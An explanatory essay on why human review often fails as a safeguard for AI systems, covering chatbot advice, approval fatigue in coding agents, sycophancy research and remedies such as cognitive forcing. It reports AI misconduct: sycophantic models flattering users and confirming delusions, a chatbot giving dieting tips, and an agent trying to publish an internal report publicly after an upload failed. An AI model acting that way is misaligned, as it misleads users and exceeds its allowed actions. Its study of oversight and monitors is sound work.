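When x is 1, N × f × e remains, and only the developer can reduce it, by lowering the number of faulty outputs or keeping them off the screen. Review can still prevent a lot of harm when p is much larger than e, as when an editor deletes a slur from an article meant for a million readers.

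The people most at risk from dangerous advice find it hardest to reject. In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it gave dieting tips. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, said it advised her to count calories and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. Maxwell recognised the advice as dangerous, but someone who is still ill might welcome it, because wanting to eat less is part of the illness. The freedom to ignore the chatbot gives such a person little protection, because it relies on their judgement about eating, which the illness has impaired.

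### Each story improves, but the stories grow alike

Some harm is visible only across many outputs. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some up to five. Readers who did not know about the help rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another, by about 11% with one AI idea.

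None of these writers had a fault to fix. A writer who rejected a good idea for the sake of variety would probably have written a worse story and made almost no difference to the variety of stories overall. A user who learns of a hidden gender bias might correct it, but even a user who knows about this pattern has good reason to keep a good idea, since the user gets the benefit and the loss of variety is spread over all readers.

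Other experiments suggest that the loss of variety is not inevitable. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with one of two models. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not with the original GPT-3. This suggests that one cause is how developers train a model, which users cannot change.

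In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed examples to more than 800 people from over 40 countries before asking them to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. When many of the examples came from AI, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative.

Much of this disagreement may come from the studies' different comparisons. Doshi and Hauser compared AI help with no help, while Ashkinaze's team compared AI examples with examples from earlier participants, which may also lead people to the same few ideas. If so, the effect of AI on variety depends on what it replaces. A novelist who used to work alone might become more conventional, whereas a student who used to copy the first search result might not. All three experiments used models that are now old, and none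 followed people for long enough to see whether they tire of the ideas the AI suggests most often.

Loss of variety in short stories is a mild harm. It would matter more in public consultations, where officials may treat a thousand similar letters as independent opinions, or in research, where a neglected idea may be the right one.

### When an agent asks for permission

Users can take as long as they like to review a draft before using it. But an AI agent can delete a file, send a message or publish a document as one step among hundreds, so a user who reads the agent's report afterwards may discover a mistake only after it has caused harm. Developers have tried to keep users in control by making agents ask before acting.

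Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company estimates that users face dozens or hundreds of them a day. Many users avoid them altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

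An approval rate of 97% would be fine if at least 97% of requests were safe, which they probably are. Approving a single request without reading it can even make sense. Suppose reading a command carefully takes 10 seconds, and one command in 10,000 would do damage that takes the user ten hours to fix. Even a reader who caught every dangerous command would save only 3.6 seconds per request on average, less than the reading takes. Yet someone who approves 200 requests a day without reading them would approve a dangerous one about every 50 working days.

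To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit, tiredness, or a reasonable inference that the session's requests were safe may explain the decline. The low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets, would also predict a low catch rate.

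An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped few commands, and auto mode also blocked all but 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate in this experiment only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and no dangerous command could actually run, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer with files to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting Claude work longer without interruption. But it found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, however, so the two groups may have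 been doing different work. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for many of its customers.

### What previews, undo functions and limits can restore

A preview lets users review an agent's work before it acts. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users are evidently reading the plans, but some rejections must be about taste or efficiency, so the figure does not show that users catch 39% of dangerous plans. Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of hundreds, and a programmer can judge whether a plan matches what they want more easily than they can judge the side effects of a long command. However, reviewing a plan cannot catch a dangerous step that the agent improvises later.

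Undo functions help by reducing the loss from mistakes that nobody caught in time. A programmer can restore an overwritten file if someone notices the problem while an earlier copy still exists, but nobody can make strangers forget a leaked document. On Anthropic's severity scale, which reflects this difference, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

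Limits on irreversible actions can prevent some of the harm that undo cannot fix. Auto mode lets routine steps through and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Once, inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do, so the user could decide before anything was published without having to approve every earlier step. However, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

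For many everyday uses of AI, user review is enough. Someone who asks for a packing list or a first draft of a diary entry is the one affected by a bad answer, can usually judge it, and can discard it without loss to anyone else. Restricting these uses would protect few people. But the developer cannot always tell them apart from riskier ones. A low-calorie meal plan is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and both may ask for it in the same words.

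## What users' ratings and reports do to later models

Users who accept a faulty output may still help prevent similar faults, because developers use their reactions to train later models. User review could therefore become a better safeguard over time, even if individual users still miss many faults. But the same process can teach a model to produce faults that users like.

### From a rating to a new model

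Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and some occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. An edit can also serve as feedback if the developer can see both versions, since the user presumably prefers the corrected one. If the user copies a letter into another program and fixes it there, the developer doesn't receive the correction. Written reports are more informative than ratings because users can explain what is wrong, but reports take more effort to write.

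Users rate only a small part of what a model could write. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which outputs they would prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how scores of this kind shape ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then gives it prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

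The part of the score that comes from users rewards what they approve of, including outputs they have misjudged. Suppose users notice a certain fault in a share m of the outputs that contain it. When they notice it, their approval falls by b percentage points. When they don't, it rises by g points, or stays the same if g is zero. On average, the fault changes approval by

(1 − m) × g − m × b.

If nobody notices a wrong date in an otherwise good answer, m and g are both zero, and ratings will not train the model to stop making the mistake. Collecting a million more ratings would not help. Ratings can reinforce a fault that users enjoy. With b = 40 and g = 5, the fault raises approval unless users notice it more than 11% of the time.

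Ratings tend to miss bias that shows up only across many outputs, and harm to people who never see the output, such as job applicants whose qualifications an AI summary leaves out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many users enjoy sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with them at the expense of truth or their interests. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. Users complained that the new version was fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI found that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

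OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a more detailed explanation. The update had combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. Neither explanation reports a test that removed only the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown.

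Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, which it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

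By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had helped both to cause the fault and to expose it, probably because a rating records whether one answer pleased one person, while people who complained had often noticed a pattern across answers.

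OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over it, even when users' reactions were positive. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. That gives users more control but may not reduce sycophancy if many of them prefer it.

### Why people reward flattery

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged that the writer had behaved badly in every case, but the models said, on average, that the writer was not at fault in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone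 who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them wrong. They then saw either a sycophantic AI answer or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic AI changed participants' average ratings, compared with the non-sycophantic AI.

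| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the expanded version that Science published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

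The imagined disputes are better evidence that participants' judgement became worse, because other people had already decided who was wrong in them. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they did it.

People still tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots when they have alternatives. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Writers who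 preferred AI drafts that overstated their opinions may similarly have put feeling understood ahead of usefulness.

People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring it, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than the others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. Developers might therefore learn more by asking whether a chatbot agreed too readily than by asking whether its answer was good, though milder flattery may be harder to spot.

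This possibility weakens the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy. The paper argues that people who choose the "better" of two answers cannot fully separate quality from agreement. This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons, but developers can ask other questions. It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and often could not separate the effect of the reward signal from that of the training method.

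### How users rate conversations that mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to look for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or that government agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

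The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held across subjects, so the popularity of relationship advice, for instance, does not explain it.

Ratings differed when there were signs that the risk had become real. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it.

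This fits the idea that people penalise only the harm they recognise. However, the method may exaggerate the contrast. The classifiers identified the second group partly by expressions of regret, and someone who regrets taking advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Ratings were also optional, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the best with a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. A developer's reward model therefore does not have to copy users' raw approval, but this one did not correct the problem either.

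### When users investigate together

The strongest argument for users as a safeguard comes from faults that they investigated together. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collected 15 cases in which people discovered a system's harmful behaviour through everyday use. Users may recognise problems that developers lack the background to see, or use a product in ways they did not foresee. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

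In the best-known case, Twitter began using an algorithm in 2018 to choose which part of a photo to show in a post's preview. Twitter reported in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the algorithm before launch by pairing faces from different groups, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and had found no racial or gender bias.

In September 2020, a user posted a picture of himself and a darker-skinned colleague on a video call, and the preview showed only the user. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the algorithm was responding to his red tie, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tried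 different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs.

Twitter then ran a larger test. Its *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people. It also reports an 8% difference in favour of women over men, although some users had suspected the opposite. Some had also suspected that the algorithm focused on women's bodies, but the company found no evidence of this.

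The original test was probably too small to find the racial bias. If a 4% difference means the algorithm chose the white person 54% of the time, 200 trials had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 1,200 trials. The users' tests could not have measured such a small difference either, and a few striking pictures did not prove a general pattern. But the users' tests showed Twitter what to investigate, and the publicity gave it a reason to do so.

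Twitter's solution was to give users more control. It began showing photos of standard shapes in full and let people see how a picture would look before they posted it. This is a good use of user choice because anyone can see whether a preview leaves out a friend, and the person posting usually wants to fix it.

### From a report to a repair

A large group can detect a fault that almost every member misses. If one user in 10,000 recognises and reports a fault, the chance that at least one of 100,000 users will do so is over 99.9%. But on average, about 10,000 people will receive the faulty output before the first report, so reporting mainly protects later users.

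One report may not be enough to make a developer act. In January 2019, more than a year before the racial bias in Twitter's image cropping became news, someone noticed that Twitter had cropped two women's heads out of a picture but kept the heads of two men. Few people joined the discussion, and it had little impact. Shen and colleagues could not establish why the later case attracted so much more attention, but they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias. Public attention is therefore an unreliable measure of how serious a fault is.

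Collecting more reports also cannot make up for a lack of diversity among the people who write them. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 university students a tool for testing the image generator Stable Diffusion. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with its pictures of "Pakistani people" until they compared them with its pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Comparisons like this appeared in 74% of the 164 reports. But the students concentrated on familiar problems. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. More students like them would probably have found more of the same problems.

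Checking the reports can introduce another bias. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter considered an output harmful. In a few cases, most of the workers could not, although everyone on the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to minorities that included few of the workers. A developer that acts only on reports most people understand may therefore discard the ones its own staff were least able to anticipate.

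Users also need a way to work together and to explain what they found. On Booking.com, guests discovered that a hotel's score never fell below 2.5 out of 10, even if they chose the worst option every time. They could tell others only through their hotel reviews, and the case attracted little publicity, although the company eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Business owners who suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews could organise on its forums, and the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits, which failed because the owners lacked scientific evidence. Industry specialists who reviewed the students' reports for Deng and colleagues valued explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom, which a thumbs-down does not provide.

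AI can help users find more faults. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping chatbot fail. Their average success rate was 4.0% without AI help and 14.2% with it. However, they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, so even people whose task is to find an AI's mistakes can rely too much on AI.

A developer must still decide to act, and may have little commercial reason to remove a fault that users like. Cheng and colleagues point out that sycophancy encourages people to return. OpenAI withdrew a model version that had done well in user tests, but only after its faults had become obvious. It could also restore an earlier version, whereas Twitter needed months to replace its automatic crop.

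A repair may also be incomplete. Google announced in 2020 that it had fixed a bias in its translation system, which assigned stereotypical genders to people in certain jobs, but users found the same problem in other languages in 2021. Developers therefore need reports detailed enough that they can try to reproduce the failure after a fix. The four industry specialists Park and colleagues interviewed wanted such reports and a record of what the testers had and had not covered.

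## Ways to make human review work better

Until a developer fixes a fault, users have to catch it themselves. Designers and employers can try to get users to check more, to make faults easier to notice, or to help users act on their doubts. Nearly all of these remedies take time, and most people use AI mainly to save time.

### Getting people to check

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add, but they don't always work. They helped people who could see from the coloured cells that the AI was wrong, but not writers who used a slanted assistant or worked from an exaggerated draft.

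What the warning says also matters. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people shortlisted job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants first read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and some read only general information. Those who read about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this may be because careful people do both. This is discouraging for companies that tell users they are in charge, because that message is similar to the one about responsibility, which did not increase checking.

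Designers can also add friction, a step that interrupts the user before an output takes effect. Friction does little if people can get past it without reading, as Claude Code's users often seem to do. Axon, an American police-technology company, requires more of the users of Draft One, its tool for turning the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report with blanks for missing details. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, officers must review the report, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy. A blank for something only the officer saw should make the officer think about that part of the report. But the digital rights group EFF found in a 2025 investigation that officers can quickly delete the blanks.

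Draft One can also test whether officers read its drafts by inserting absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, for them to find and delete. Police departments have to turn this option on, and few seem to want it. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". EFF reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards against unread reports on at least three occasions.

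Planting an absurd sentence in a draft tests only whether someone has read the text. An officer who deletes a planted sentence about a squirrel may still miss that the AI has turned a suspect's "yeah", meaning "I'm listening", into an admission. A department could learn more by comparing drafts with final reports, but Axon's Draft One does not keep its drafts. Axon's product manager said this was deliberate, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for the company's customers.

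Realistic planted errors can test whether reviewers notice faults as well as whether they read the output, but measuring one person's catch rate takes many of them. If a reviewer catches 30 out of 50, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be between 46% and 74%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the results apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. For example, a reviewer who finds every wrong date may still overlook a missing allergy. The organisation must also remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses.

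Where an automated monitor decides what people see, a test of human review has to cover the monitor as well as the people. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes that AI companies plant flaws in agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. A company would do badly on this measure if its monitors rarely passed the flaws on, even if its reviewers caught every flaw they saw.

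### Sources and explanations

A user who checks an output still needs some way to tell whether it is wrong. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources and explanations help. They asked 308 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

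| What came with the answer | How often people agreed when the AI was right | How often people agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them tell the difference, though they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. (With nothing added, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

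If these rates held for other models, adding explanations to sources would increase the total number of right answers whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time, but users would also miss more of the model's mistakes. Whether to include explanations with such a model therefore depends on whether a company wants the highest overall accuracy or relies on users to catch errors.

Sources can help only people who use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

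Other experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. In small mazes, the route made no difference because people could solve them almost as easily without it. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" did not help in medium-sized mazes, because people had to work out the route from the words.

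Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Consistent with this, paying people more for accuracy also reduced over-reliance. This explains why explanations helped with the mazes, where people could see when a line went through a wall, but not with the factual questions, where a fluent paragraph about Brazil gave them more claims to check. A good explanation of an AI-written summary might therefore link each sentence to the passage it came from instead of giving reasons to believe it.

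### Marking doubtful passages

Software can also direct attention to the parts of an output most likely to be wrong. Some of the wrong explanations in the Brazil experiment contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, since most people evidently overlook or ignore them.

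Even a short check can be worthwhile if it starts with the lines most likely to be wrong. When Lijo let an AI reviewer look up only one line of a financial brief, it picked the line with the planted error 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random choice would. The test involved no people, but marking the doubtful lines might similarly help a person who has only a minute to check.

Marking has drawbacks, though. Software that can identify an error with certainty could usually correct it, so marks are most useful where detection is uncertain. Marks may also lead people to skip everything unmarked and miss the errors there.

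### Asking for the user's answer first

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while the others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

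When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. The three versions of cognitive forcing worked about equally well.

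This improvement did not raise people's overall score. They chose the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with cognitive forcing and 56% without it. These figures imply that forcing lowered their accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right.

Showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not help people who saw its suggestion immediately. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chooses the design its users like best may let more errors through.

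A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no benefit from cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's classification before they answered. The other half gave their own answer first and could then change it.

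The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there was a caught error. Physicians who had answered before seeing the AI's answer caught 52% of the errors, and the others caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain this gap, so the trial does not prove that cognitive forcing did harm, but it is good evidence against a large benefit.

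Physicians in the cognitive forcing group often started with the right answer and then changed it. Their first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, but their confidence fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI because they had heard it was 96% accurate. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported one when asked directly.

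The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the participants counted as physicians were final-year medical students, and nobody could examine a patient or see other records. The AI's performance declined in the same order for everyone, and failures in real use may be slower and harder to spot. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the low accuracy there may have had more than one cause.

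The difference between the two experiments may come from how much people trusted their own answers. Someone who has identified the rice in a picture of a meal can look again and confirm it. A doctor who thinks they heard a faint murmur has less to support their judgment when a supposedly excellent system disagrees. If so, cognitive forcing will work best for tasks where people can confirm their own answers.

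### Training, time and authority

People who notice a possible fault may still let it through if they lack the confidence, time or authority to act. Training is the usual remedy, but it leaves many errors uncorrected. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which physicians with training in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions and were 84.9% accurate on average. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases, and average accuracy was 73.3%. If the other three cases were unaffected, accuracy fell by about 23 percentage points on the cases with errors. Both groups had been trained, so the trial does not show how much the training helped.

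*The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare*, a commentary based on workshops and observation in hospitals, argues that constant training in digital skills adds to clinicians' workload and gives a false sense of security, because it does not make them software experts. Practice on cases with known answers may be more useful than general lessons about AI, since people in earlier experiments tended to do better when they learned whether they were right.

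Staff need time to apply their training, so the workload an employer sets limits how thorough their reviews can be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank employee who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that manages loans. In an eight-hour day without breaks, this leaves 96 seconds for each proposal.

Reviewers also need the power to stop what they object to. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says that the people who oversee an AI system must have the authority and the technical means to change it or switch it off. The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania overruled wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. But requiring approval makes it harder to disagree with the AI than to agree with it, and employers who want independent judgement could require reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

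In the older experiments on automation, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable, which is different from being told that they are responsible. An employer can hold people accountable by going over a sample of their decisions with them, including bad outputs they accepted and good ones they rejected. Penalising people only for accepting bad outputs would encourage them to reject everything.

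### A second reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer

A second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake if both have seen the AI's answer. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, groups who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were right on only about a fifth of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If a group that had not seen them had also answered those questions, and the two groups failed independently, the chance that at least one was right would have risen to about 50%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some questions are hard for everyone. Someone would also have to decide which reviewer was right when they disagreed.

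Stanley makes a similar argument about police reports. An officer's memory and the camera footage are separate pieces of evidence, but a report that AI writes from the footage adds no independent account and may reshape the officer's memory. He suggests that officers could instead record a spoken account, which a computer would transcribe and tidy up. The court would then have the officer's own version, and the officer would still avoid most of the typing.

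An independent second opinion is expensive because the second reviewer has to do the task from scratch. An employer who ordered one for every output would save little or nothing by using AI. Second opinions make more sense for high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest.

### The duty to oversee without the means

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the makers of AI agents give users a duty they cannot perform. Companies and regulators tell users to review and audit the agents' work, but the products give users almost none of the mechanisms they need to do this well. Users must pursue their own goal while judging plans and actions that appear faster than anyone can read. Constant use also weakens the skills that oversight requires.

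They recommend combining several remedies. Developers would make users record their own view before seeing the agent's, and would group related actions so that people could judge them together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also plant errors and give reviewers who missed them a rest or more training. Nobody who benefits from approving an output would be its only reviewer, and employers would drop targets that reward volume alone.

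Some of these measures have an advantage over warnings because they don't depend on the reviewer being alert. A scheduled break, for example, happens even if the reviewer doesn't feel tired. But monitoring staff for signs of fatigue is a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them might also leave a page open without reading it.

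One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper argues that the two differ because a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works. Some evidence also suggests that experience can make review worse, since the testers of Claude Code caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but they reject the objection that these will solve the problem, because no interface can fix an impossible workload or give reviewers expertise they lack.

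Their account of the problem has better support than their remedies. They draw on many studies of fatigue, lost skill and automation bias, but nobody has tested all the remedies together. The heart-sound trial, published three months later, casts doubt on the remedy of having reviewers record their own view first, because physicians who did so performed no better.

### When another remedy costs less

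As a model improves, it takes longer to find each remaining error by review. In the experiment with factual questions, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they clicked on a source, and they were 13 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer. If clicking caused the whole difference, users would spend about 16 extra minutes for each additional error they caught with a model that is wrong half the time, as in the experiment, and about 160 minutes with a model that is wrong 5% of the time. That much time is worth spending when an error could lead to someone getting the wrong medicine, but not when the error is about the population of Brazil.

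When a fault affects many people, fixing the model usually takes less work than having each person check for it. A million one-minute checks take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. If developers could remove the fault with less work than that, the fix would save time overall and also protect people who never check. In the example of the 300 loan proposals, the agent had proposed freezing customers' accounts because of something it had inferred about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues for keeping that inference out of the agent's planning instead of asking the employee to catch its effects.

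Employers can also monitor a system's record instead of relying on each user to notice a decline. A hospital that later learned the correct diagnoses could have spotted the failing heart-sound system quickly. The AI made four or more errors in ten cases in the second block, and a system that is 96% accurate has less than one chance in 2,000 of doing that. The legal scholar Nicholson Price goes further, in a proposal summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, which would show whether it is safe without a tired doctor catching its errors. He also wants experts to check random samples once it is in use.

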